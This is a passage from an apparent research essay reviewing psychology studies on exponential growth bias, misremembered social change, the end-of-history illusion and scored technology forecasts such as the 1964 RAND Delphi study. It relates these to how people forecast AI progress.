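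In the second study, a random half of the participants read a warning before guessing the case numbers for 17 to 23 March. They read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses curved upward more than those of the other half but still fell short of the real figures. The participants who read the warning also supported social distancing more strongly.

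In the third study, participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Half made the estimate in one go, and half worked through it in five steps of three days. The step-by-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, and this group gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. In a statistical analysis by Lammers and colleagues, the higher estimates accounted for the difference in support.

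Earlier researchers had mostly failed to correct the bias, which persists even when people are paid for accuracy or have more mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn this time because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. If so, a similar warning might help less with a quantity people care less about, such as the length of the software tasks an AI can complete.

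Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the step-by-step study in November 2020 with about 120 German students of political science. Most had recently finished school mathematics and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months, but the students still underestimated it badly. Those who learned that they could double the number every three days, and who had space to write down each step, gave average estimates 142% higher than the rest. They were also more in favor of limits on social contact. The two groups did not differ significantly in their views on closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

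Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and found that many participants had entered implausibly high numbers at the first step. They suspect that 10 to 15% had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. In most surveys careless answers only add noise, but here nothing stops a careless guess from being far too high, so such guesses raise the average. The size of the American effect is therefore doubtful, but the effect had the same direction in a second country.

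### How the growth is stated and drawn

Two descriptions of the same growth can produce very different forecasts. On 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students at Swiss universities to imagine a country with 974 infections and to estimate, without a calculator, how many it would have 30 days later. They excluded students of science, engineering and mathematics. Half the students, chosen at random, read the daily growth rate, and the rest read the doubling time.

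| What participants read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 256,000 | 67% |

Students who read that cases grew 26% a day gave roughly the answer that would have been right for 9%. Giving doubling times improved the estimates for both the faster and the slower epidemic, and removed the underestimate for the slower one. So people do not always guess too low, and these students did well when they had a clear doubling time and few doublings to work through. The slower epidemic doubles fewer than four times in 30 days, while the faster one doubles ten times.

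How well people judge growth depends more on the number of doublings than on the number of years. A quantity that doubles every 12 months will double three times in the next three years, and a person who knows that doubling time may judge the growth quite well by instinct. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double eight or nine times in the same period. That is close to the number of doublings in the case where even the better-informed students gave estimates that were only a quarter of the right answer.

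The students also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the spread from 26% a day to 9%. Most answers were far below the correct figure of about 985,000, and further off than the same students' answers to the two separate growth questions would suggest. Arguments about AI often involve this kind of question, because people disagree about whether progress will slow. After three years, METR's time horizons would be about 11 times longer at their recent pace than at the older one, and someone who senses only that the older pace is "a bit slower" will miss most of that difference.

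Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. When Schonger and Sele asked participants how they thought others had answered the question about the faster epidemic, 83% of those who had read growth rates and 91% of those who had read doubling times thought the others had guessed too low. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own answers. The paper also distinguishes arithmetic errors from a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works. A pocket calculator can fix only the arithmetic errors.

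A graph's scale can help with some judgements and mislead on others. On an ordinary (linear) scale, equal distances up the axis stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal multiples, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 95 students in Lithuania the same invented case numbers for three countries on one scale or the other. When asked how many cases Spain had on a given day, 86% answered correctly from the linear graph and 42% from the logarithmic one, because many read a point midway between 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 60% answered correctly from the linear graph and 96% from the logarithmic one. When predicting a number, students guessed too low from the linear graph and too high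 from the logarithmic one.

Plotting AI time horizons on a logarithmic scale would probably help readers see that the trend is steady, but make them worse at judging how far apart two points on it are. Computer science students were at first no better at reading such scales than foreign language students. A short lesson on how to read them reduced errors in both groups, though the computer science students learned more from it.

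Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people also made much smaller errors when growth was presented as a falling series. For example, a report could give the land available per person, which falls as the population grows. About a quarter of the participants who saw falling numbers continued the series correctly.

In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) came closer to actual forecasting by using real data. In March 2020 they showed 334 people from 43 countries three weekly totals of coronavirus cases from an unnamed country and asked for the totals in weeks four and five. The countries were Germany, the United States, France and Spain. Each forecast within 5% of the truth could earn a bonus. For the early part of the outbreaks, the average total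 in week five was 9,189, and the median forecast was 1,081. For the later part, the figures were 55,934 and 18,000.

To compare errors across countries, Banerjee and colleagues calculated

bias = (ln actual − ln forecast) / (ln actual − ln last figure shown)

A correct forecast scores 0, and a no-change forecast scores 1. The median score was 0.42 for forecasts one week ahead and 0.46 for two weeks ahead. The typical participant expected somewhat more than half of the growth, measured in logarithms, which is far more than the fifth or less that Wagenaar and his colleagues had found. The median forecasts also curved upward rather than following a straight line, but not steeply enough.

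Some of this shortfall may not be a mistake, because Banerjee and colleagues chose four countries that the virus had hit especially hard by 21 March. A participant who saw three early totals could not know that the country would be among the worst affected, and a sensible forecast for countries with similar early totals would have been lower than what happened in these four.

Participants who saw the three totals as plain numbers had a smaller bias than those who saw them on a graph. People from countries with at least 1,000 cases did worse than people from countries with fewer than 100, although living through fast growth might be expected to teach people to foresee it. The countries differed in many other ways, and Banerjee and colleagues could only guess that hope or reassuring official messages were the reason. People with a larger bias reported following safety advice less, but this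 is a correlation, whereas the difference between numbers and graphs is a causal effect.

### Asking people what AI can do

Meikle's (2018) doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, applies these ideas to AI in six studies with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. Each study paid 10 to 30 cents. Meikle expected people to underestimate AI because it improves exponentially, and to resist the conclusion that it will overtake humans because they dislike that conclusion.

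On 19 September 2017, 213 people read a list of 12 tasks and gave the year in which they expected computers or robots to be able to do each one, or to have already done it. Meikle counted four of the tasks as already done and four as arguable. The table lists those eight.

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Share who said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
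| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a person | arguable | 2025 | 15% |
| Write music that passes as human | arguable | 2030 | 30% |
| Write programs comparable to human ones | arguable | 2030 | 15% |
| Write news articles that pass as human | arguable | 2030 | 29% |

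Nobody thought computers could do the last four tasks yet. The median answer was 2030 for hosting a game show and 2050 for organizing a fundraiser. More than half of the participants thought a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay, and 73% thought one would never found a religion.

The poker result is well supported, since an AI system called Libratus had beaten four professionals over 20 days earlier that year. The evidence for the cancer date is much weaker and seems to come from a 2016 television interview about IBM's Watson, which had recommended the same treatments as doctors for 99% of 1,000 patients. Choosing a treatment is different from identifying a cancer, so a participant who answered 2030 was not clearly wrong. Participants may also have pictured a dependable everyday tool when Meikle meant a first demonstration.

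Even if its dates were perfect, this study would measure how well people keep up with the news. Someone who has never heard of Libratus will name a future year for poker however well they understand exponential growth. The study supports the claim that many people start from an out-of-date picture of AI, but it does not show that they misjudge how fast AI is improving, because Meikle did not ask the same people to do both tasks.

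In the next study, Meikle gave 388 people one of two questions that researchers had earlier put to AI experts. He predicted that laypeople would expect slower progress, but the results contradicted this.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most human jobs, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| AI that can do most human jobs, laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
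| AI that passes as human in an hour's typed conversation, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI that passes as human in an hour's typed conversation, laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |

Laypeople gave the same year as the experts or an earlier one every time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, after several famous AI successes. It still shows that the public did not generally expect advanced AI later than the experts did.

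In one study, the median layperson expected AI to identify cancers in 2030. In the other, the median layperson gave AI an even chance of passing for human through an hour's conversation by the same year. The matching dates are odd, because the conversation is surely the harder task. One possible explanation is that people pick a round year that means "fairly soon" or "a long way off" without working forward from the present state of the technology. If so, their dates are weak evidence of how they extend trends.

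### Growth without a calculator

Meikle measured the growth bias itself by having 455 people imagine a bank account that starts with $1 and grows at a fixed yearly rate. Each person saw one of six rates and was told to guess the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. These are the shares who guessed too low.

| Yearly growth | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
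| 25% | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

At 10% interest over 20 years, chance could nearly explain the result, because 61% of 77 people is not far from half. At 50% interest, the correct balance is $3,325 after 20 years and about $11 million after 40, but the reported errors imply typical guesses of about $40 and $135.

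Meikle concludes that people get worse as growth gets faster, and the share who guess too low does rise until the growth rate reaches about 50%. He also measures error in dollars, which almost has to rise with the growth rate because the right answers range from under $7 to numbers with 32 digits. More important for AI, the periods he uses are long. Even growth of 25% means more than six doublings in 20 years, and a forecast for 2029 covers that many only if AI keeps improving at about the recent pace measured by METR.

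Meikle accepts that the ban on calculating is a weakness, since a person who knows the growth rate of computing power can work out where it leads. The ban makes sense for measuring intuition, but much of the public argument about AI forecasts is between people who have seen the trend on a chart and can extrapolate it with a spreadsheet. They disagree mainly about whether the trend will continue.

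Meikle and Bonner published related work in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. A University of Kansas press release from that April, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred participants. In it, Meikle offers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and says the doubled penny would be worth "more than 184 billion dollars." The correct value is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

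### Bad news and disbelief

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants to be true. Meikle's last three studies tested whether it makes people reject forecasts about AI.

In the first experiment, 802 people chose how much more or less intelligent computers were than humans, with options from a hundred to a million times. They then chose how fast computers were improving, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle showed them what their answers implied for 50 years ahead. For example, someone who chose humans as a thousand times more intelligent and growth of 50% a year saw that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Agreement with the implied result, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen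 growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

Meikle reads the gap as reluctance to see humans overtaken. But a gap of a quarter of a point is small, and participants may have found it easier to believe that computers would overtake an animal. It is also not irrational to reject what follows from one's own guesses. A person who picks 50% a year almost at random, and then learns that it leads to an absurd-looking number, has good reason to doubt the 50%. Lewis's objection that AI capability has no scale of equal units also applies to "a thousand times more intelligent".

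Next, 639 people rated how much they agreed with four forecasts, after writing a paragraph on how they would feel if each came true. Some read a plain version, for example that by 2060 computers and robots will be capable of most tasks that humans can complete today. Others read the same forecast with a good consequence added, such as the freedom to pursue their passions, or a bad one, such as mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain forecasts, 4.15 with good consequences and 3.66 with bad ones. The half-point drop is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, but larger than the chimpanzee effect and unlikely to be due to chance.

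It is less clear which claim people were rejecting. One bad version joined a forecast about capability, that computers will be able to do most tasks, with a social effect, mass unemployment. Someone who fully accepts the first but doubts the second should disagree with the whole sentence. Another bad version added that humans would no longer be permitted to drive, which is a prediction about law. The good versions also joined two claims, and agreement with those did not fall, so combining claims can't by itself explain the drop. But participants may have thought the bad consequences less likely to follow than the good ones, and Meikle did not ask about the capability and the consequence separately.

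In the final study, 909 people read figures on how many American jobs computers would either help humans with or take from them. The number grew by a fixed 50,000 a year, by 10% a year or by 50% a year. Participants then rated their agreement with a statement that computers would reach essentially all jobs by a given date, with abundance in the pleasant version and poverty in the unpleasant one. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. Across the growth rates, it fell from 3.99 with the slowest growth to 3.63 with the fastest.

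The growth result is hard to interpret because each growth rate came with a different date. The slowest growth reached all jobs in 4516 and the fastest in 2055, and people could reasonably find a claim about the next 38 years harder to accept than one about the next 2,500. The date for the fastest growth also seems to be wrong. Participants read that there were 125 million jobs in total, and 50,000 jobs growing at 50% a year would reach that number before 2040, so that group judged a slower forecast than their figures implied.

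Meikle predicted that unpleasantness would matter more when growth was fast, because people would then have more room to talk themselves out of the conclusion. The data did not show this. He suggests the sample was too small, but with 909 people any such effect is probably slight. The results suggest a general dislike of unpleasant forecasts, which lowers agreement by about the same amount however fast the growth.

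Wishes can also push forecasts upward. Meikle accepts that AI experts may expect breakthroughs too early because they are working on them. He reports asking Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said probably not until 2025 or 2030. In a pilot survey of 100 people on Mechanical Turk, the median answer was 2055. Meikle took this as a sign that the public underrates AI. In late 2026, self-driving cars still cover only a tiny share of American miles, so the public's answer currently looks better than the experts' view as Russell described it.

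### Technology older than oneself

How much people dislike a forecast may depend more on their age than on its content. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 American adults. In the first, everyone read the same description of aerogel, an extremely light solid that few people have heard of. Some were told it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others 15 years after. Those told it was invented before their birth rated its effect on society about 0.25 standard deviations more favorably.

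The other studies used more than 60 real technologies. Fisher said in an interview for Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022) that people were steadily more skeptical of a technology the later in their lives it had appeared. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, found similarly that people thought the more recent inventions and social changes on a list were more corrupting of young people. This result was exploratory, and newer things might really do more harm.

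Only the aerogel experiment separates the age of a technology from what it does, and its result is uncertain. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher* (Wu, 2025) repeated it with 396 Americans. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.15 when aerogel was presented as older than the participant and 1.04 when it was presented as younger. The difference is 0.10 standard deviations, and chance would often produce one that large. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 0.30, so the data are consistent with both no effect and the original effect. About one in six participants had already heard of aerogel and may not have believed the false date, but excluding them did not change the result.

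The effect, if real, concerns how people value a technology. Smiley and Fisher did not ask anyone how fast aerogel would spread or what it would change. The effect could still influence forecasts of AI through motivated reasoning: people who see AI as an intrusion on normal life may dislike predictions of rapid progress and therefore doubt them. A child born in 2020 will grow up used to chatbots and may not have this resistance. But this explanation requires both the aerogel effect and motivated reasoning to hold, and the evidence for the aerogel effect is weaker.

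### From a growth sum to a forecast about society

In the growth experiments, the researcher knows the rule. The account earns 10% every year, or infections double every three days, and any answer that departs from the rule is wrong. Forecasters of AI don't know whether any such rule will hold until 2029. Most things that grow exponentially run into a limit, as Schonger and Sele note, and a person who expects growth to slow will often be right. People may guess too low in the experiments partly because expecting growth to slow serves them well elsewhere.

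In the pandemic experiments, a correct calculation could still give a forecast far from the outcome. The German students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 on 25 March. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million by 9 April. The country had recorded fewer than half a million by then, because many Americans were staying at home and the doubling time had lengthened. A student who did the arithmetic correctly would therefore have given a forecast more than three times too high. The calculation was still a useful warning of what could happen without a response, and the response was part of the reason it was wrong. Forecasts of AI's social effects face the same difficulty, because governments and firms may act on them.

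The laboratory task is closest to forecasting AI capability when a single number has a well-measured trend, as METR's time horizon does. The bias should cause the largest errors in these forecasts, among people who go by feel and have never seen the doubling time. It should matter very little for the many social quantities that change slowly. Something that grows by 5% a year will be 15.8% above today's level after three years, and a straight-line forecast gives 15%. Someone who expects too little change in employment or school enrollment over three years must be making some other mistake, such as overlooking a cause that has not yet begun to act.

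Society also has no starting value or growth rate. To judge whether daily life will be very different in 2029, a person has to choose what to look at, decide how much each thing matters and guess how institutions will react. A lesson in compound growth helps with none of this. The corrections that worked in 2020 gave people the growth rule and a way to apply it, and even then they clearly changed the German students' views on only one of four policies.

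To test this directly for AI, researchers could show a random half of the participants a dated record of what AI systems could and could not do over the past few years. They would then ask everyone for separate dated forecasts of AI's capabilities and its social effects, and score both for accuracy. Lammers and colleagues judged their lesson by whether it raised estimates, which was reasonable because nearly everyone's estimates were too low. For AI, raising everyone's estimates of progress would improve the forecasts that are too low but worsen those that are already too high, such as the experts' forecasts for self-driving cars.

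## Whether people know how much society has changed

A forecaster who projects the recent past forward has to remember it correctly. Researchers can check whether people remember past public attitudes correctly, because polling organisations have asked representative samples of Americans the same questions for decades.

### Attitudes in memory and in the polls

In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (2022), Mastroianni and Dana compared poll results with Americans' estimates of them. To avoid choosing the topics themselves, they asked 150 people online to name social issues on which opinion had changed over the past 50 years. They then found 51 poll questions on such issues that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart. Each member of a representative group of 943 Americans saw 20 of the questions and estimated what share of the public had given a particular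 answer at the earliest and latest dates on record.

One person's guess about a poll from 1978 is likely to be poor, but random errors should cancel out when many guesses are averaged. Yet the average guess was wrong about the amount of change on 49 of the 51 questions.

| Average belief about the change | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too large | 29 | The rise since 1978 in willingness to vote for a woman as president |
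| Too small | 10 | The fall since 1990 in opposition to a close relative marrying someone of another race |
| Wrong direction | 10 | Support for banning handguns, which people thought had risen since 1987 and which had fallen |
| About right | 2 | |

The "wrong direction" group also includes questions on which people saw no change where there was some, or some where there was none.

In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni describes several failed explanations for why people misjudge social change. Older people, who had lived through more of the period, were as far off as younger ones. Women were no better than men at judging changes in attitudes to gender. People on opposite sides of an issue made similar mistakes, so wishful thinking explained little. The best explanation was a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present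 is much more liberal. In a second study, people overestimated shifts in the liberal direction, and did so more on questions they considered more political.

Immigration was an exception. People thought support for limiting it had grown, when it had fallen. Mastroianni suspects they inferred public opinion from Donald Trump's election. He cites Tankard and Paluck, who surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. People's own support did not change, but after the ruling they thought others supported it more. Someone who uses AI headlines to infer how society has changed could make the same mistake.

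A mistaken memory of this kind can reverse a forecast. The table extends two changes that Mastroianni reports, each for another period of the same length, once using the change people believed had happened and once using the change the polls recorded.

| Share of Americans who want to | Change people believed in | Change in the polls | Forecast from the belief | Forecast from the polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
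| Limit immigration | 42% to 56% | 42% to 35% | 70% | 28% |
| Ban assault weapons | 48% to 58% | 58% to 48% | 68% | 38% |

Both forecasts could be wrong, but a person with the wrong history would start 30 or 40 points away from a person with the right one. Telling people the right history may not help much. In Mastroianni and Dana's pilot studies, showing participants the real figures made no difference, mainly because participants did not believe them.

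Hindsight bias should make people remember too little change, but for attitudes the most common error was to remember too much.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think this verdict is too harsh because it expects people to be as precise as a poll. They reanalysed the data together with two similar studies, 2,236 people in all, to test whether people knew which attitudes had changed, in which direction and how fast. The correlation between believed and actual change was 0.71 or 0.72 in each study, where 1 would be perfect. Among people who thought an attitude had changed, 70% got the direction right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

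Both sides can be right, because a correlation ignores scale. If people believed every change was twice its true size, their estimates would still have a correlation of 1 with the actual changes. Americans seem to know roughly which attitudes changed most but misjudge by how much. A correlation of 0.71 also leaves about half of the variation between questions unexplained.

Vartanova and her colleagues found one pattern that matters for AI. People tended to underestimate the very fastest changes, such as the growth in support for same-sex marriage. Partial knowledge would produce this pattern, because people who are unsure how much an attitude changed will guess closer to the typical amount, and so overestimate slow changes and underestimate fast ones.

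### The end-of-history illusion

People seem to expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show and gave them a short personality questionnaire. They then randomly assigned each person to fill it in again, either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to do ten years later. They measured the size of the gap between the two sets of answers, ignoring its direction.

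The study compared people of each age with people ten years older, so that the predictions of 30-year-olds and the memories of 40-year-olds covered the same decade of life. Across the whole age range, the younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. Other groups showed the same pattern for basic values, such as security and success, and for preferences, such as a favorite type of music.

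The gap could mean that 30-year-olds expect too little change or that 40-year-olds remember too much. To find out which, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate study that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later. They compared the data using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls as they diverge. It was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so people remembered about as much change as the separate study had measured but predicted less.

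This is suggestive, but the two studies used different questionnaires, and Quoidbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the scores directly. People also answer a little differently from one day to the next, which makes personality look less stable over ten years than it is. The close match between remembered and measured change may therefore be partly luck.

Their other check used facts harder to misremember. They asked 7,130 people to name a few current preferences and their best friend, and to say whether each had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same in ten years. Again people recalled more change than they predicted. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the researchers cited no data showing that such memories are accurate.

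Jarrett raises a subtler problem that also applies to social forecasts. Suppose a person's extraversion is as likely to rise by one point as to fall by one. The average outcome is no change, so a careful person may predict none, although a change is certain. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", which doesn't require them to give a direction. The gap remained, but nobody has a record of how much people change "as a person", so these memories could not be checked.

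The gap may also depend on culture. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students in Britain and Macau similar questions.

| Average change over ten years | British, remembered | British, expected | Chinese, remembered | Chinese, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| Values questionnaire | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
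| "How much have your values changed?" (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.83 | 4.68 | 4.67 |

On both questionnaires, the British and Chinese students expected about the same amount of change, but the Chinese students remembered less. Guo and Spina attribute this to the past feeling closer to Chinese participants, since people assume that less has changed since a time that feels closer. If they are right, part of the illusion in Western samples comes from memory. But when asked directly about values, the British students also expected less change than the Chinese students did.

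These students were about 20, so the decade they remembered began in childhood. Someone who expects to change less between 20 and 30 than between 10 and 20 is probably right. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* similarly reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open but did not expect to become more so, and describes this as consistent with earlier research on how openness develops with age. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing people of different ages over the same decade of life.

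Newer evidence also supports their claim about personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants ranked the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. In data on 166,971 people in four countries, these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The comparison is relative, so it can't show that people expect too little change overall. Wright and colleagues think the misconception is specific to personality.

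It is risky to apply the end of history illusion to society, because none of the participants in the studies by Quoidbach and colleagues predicted anything about the world. A person who thinks their own taste in music is settled may still expect the music industry to be transformed. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people like themselves as they are and don't want to imagine becoming someone else, which has no obvious counterpart for society. They also suggest that people find it hard to picture how they will change, and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely. This explanation does carry over to society, since a person who can't picture work in 2029 might make the same mistake. But if people judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine something, they should also overestimate the likelihood of changes that are easy to picture.

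People's beliefs about those they know can also differ from their beliefs about society. In a study from *The illusion of moral decline*, Americans compared how kind and honest people were in 2005 and 2020. They thought people in general had got worse, but that the people they had known in both years had got better.

### Forecasts from the first months of the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, to forecast how American society would change, on a scale from a 50% fall to a 50% rise. They then compared the answers with national surveys and official statistics in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (2023).

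| Subject | Scientists right about direction after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditionalism | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |
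| Birth rate | – | 54% |
| *Average* | *50.5%* | *35.1%* |

The scientists did only as well as a coin toss after six months and worse after twelve. Most got the direction right for depression, polarization, trust and charitable giving, but they significantly overestimated the size of the change in all but charitable giving. The 394 other Americans did no better or worse than the scientists. In both groups, more confident people got the direction right more often but also overestimated the size more.

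Six months later, Hutcherson and colleagues asked new groups how much the same things had changed since April. The scientists were right about the direction of change 51.9% of the time, so judging those six months afterwards was almost as hard as predicting them. On the subjects where most forecasts had been wrong, even more of the judgements about the past were wrong. This weakens the explanation that the forecasts failed only because governments heeded the warnings and prevented the harm, since people looking back should have noticed if that had happened.

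Two features of the study may have encouraged large answers. Hutcherson and colleagues chose topics that psychological theories linked to the pandemic, and the scale ran to 50% in each direction, which may have acted as an anchor. *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times* (Diep, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested how such a scale affects judgements about the past. In it, 644 Americans estimated how 13 aspects of society had changed over the first six or twelve months of the pandemic. Those who could type in any number were more accurate than those who used the same kind of scale.

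Participants in Diep's study were too pessimistic, most clearly about depression, deaths, violent crime, unemployment and charitable donations. A majority got the direction of change right on only five of the 13 subjects: depression, life satisfaction, explicit prejudice, charitable giving and religiosity. On the other eight they did no better than chance or got it wrong. They judged change over six months better than change over a full year, so judgements that look back several years may be even less accurate. People who took longer over their answers tended to do better, but those with more general knowledge did not. The scientists studied by Hutcherson and colleagues mostly got life satisfaction wrong, even in hindsight, so success on a single subject may depend on the sample or on the statistic chosen as the truth.

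Scientists might do better with data and time to build a model. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of researchers more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, polarization and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams forecast from November 2020 with six more months of data. The organisers scored accuracy as

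mean absolute scaled error = average size of the forecast errors / average month-to-month change in the past data

A score of 1 means that the forecast was as accurate as predicting, in the earlier data, that each month would equal the one before. The teams' average score was worse than 1 on nine of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second. A score of 1 was hard to achieve, because the teams forecast up to a year ahead during a crisis, while the predictions they were compared with looked only one month ahead, mostly in calmer times.

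A fairer comparison is between the teams and simple methods forecasting the same months. The organisers used the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes drawn at random from the past. The teams beat all three on one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarization in the second tournament, their errors were about twice those of the straight line. In the first tournament, the teams were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, though they did better on a few measures, most clearly life satisfaction. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck played a large part. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject and members from several disciplines, relied on past data and used simpler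 models.

### The direction of the errors

A forecaster who does worse than a forecast of no change has either expected a change in the wrong direction or expected more than twice the change that came. Let D be the change that occurs and F the change that someone forecasts. The person's forecast misses by |F − D| and the no-change forecast misses by |D|, so the person does better only if F has the same sign as D and is less than twice its size. Anyone who gets the direction right but expects too little change will therefore beat the no-change forecast.

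The psychologists in 2020 made both kinds of mistake. On six of ten subjects they predicted the direction of change no better than chance, and on three of the other four they expected too much change. Their errors came from a crisis that made large changes easy to imagine, and they might have forecast smaller changes in a quieter year. But people also form expectations of AI amid striking news, and Hutcherson and colleagues found that those who relied on news reports to judge recent change were less accurate than those who did not.

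People do not consistently underestimate social change in general. If they did, a forecaster could correct for it by raising every estimate. Raising Americans' estimates of how much attitudes have changed could have improved the answers to ten of the 51 questions, but would have made at least 29 worse.

The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that people underrated the fastest changes in attitudes, as they underrate fast compound growth in the laboratory. They may also underrate change in their own personalities. AI capability has been changing fast, so people may well underrate that too, which AI forecasting tournaments can test. Most social quantities change slowly, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat for those. Forecasters have to say in advance which few will change quickly, which is difficult. Support for same-sex marriage was one attitude among dozens, and people underestimated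 its rise even in hindsight.

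## Older technology forecasts, checked against what happened

Several researchers have scored forecasts that experts made in the 1960s about the year 2000, or in the 1990s about 2020. These records cover more fields and longer periods than any record of AI forecasts. Most of the forecasts predict that some invention will exist by a certain date, so they mainly test judgement about what technology can do.

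### The 1964 Delphi study

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, began asking experts what to expect over the next 50 years. Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe the procedure, known as the Delphi method, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, half of whom worked or consulted for RAND. Six panels each took one subject, such as automation or space, and answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds, panelists read a summary of the group's answers, with reasons for unusual opinions, and could revise their own. They never debated face to face. The forecast for each invention was the year by which the median panelist thought it had an even chance of existing.

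The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, common organ transplants, worldwide satellite communication and automatic translation. By 2000, they expected a human landing on Mars, fusion power, regional weather control and general immunization against bacteria and viruses.

No one seems to have scored the whole study by itself. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) lists 13 forecasts that he considers on target, including oral contraceptives, artificial organs and reliable weather forecasts. He also lists five big misses, including fusion power, weather control and the Mars landing. He calls this review cursory, and it is also generous. All 13 hits come from the science panel's chart of 31 items, while the four panels that dealt with inventions charted more than 130 between them. He does not list the Moon base as a miss.

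He also ignores dates and some of the original wording when he counts hits. He counts automatic translation, but most people first used it on the web around 2000, well after 1984. He also counts "psychotropic drugs", but the panel had forecast wide and accepted use of drugs that produce specific changes in personality. The panel's median date for this moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 over three rounds, and the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. This growing agreement is not evidence that the panelists were right.

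### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

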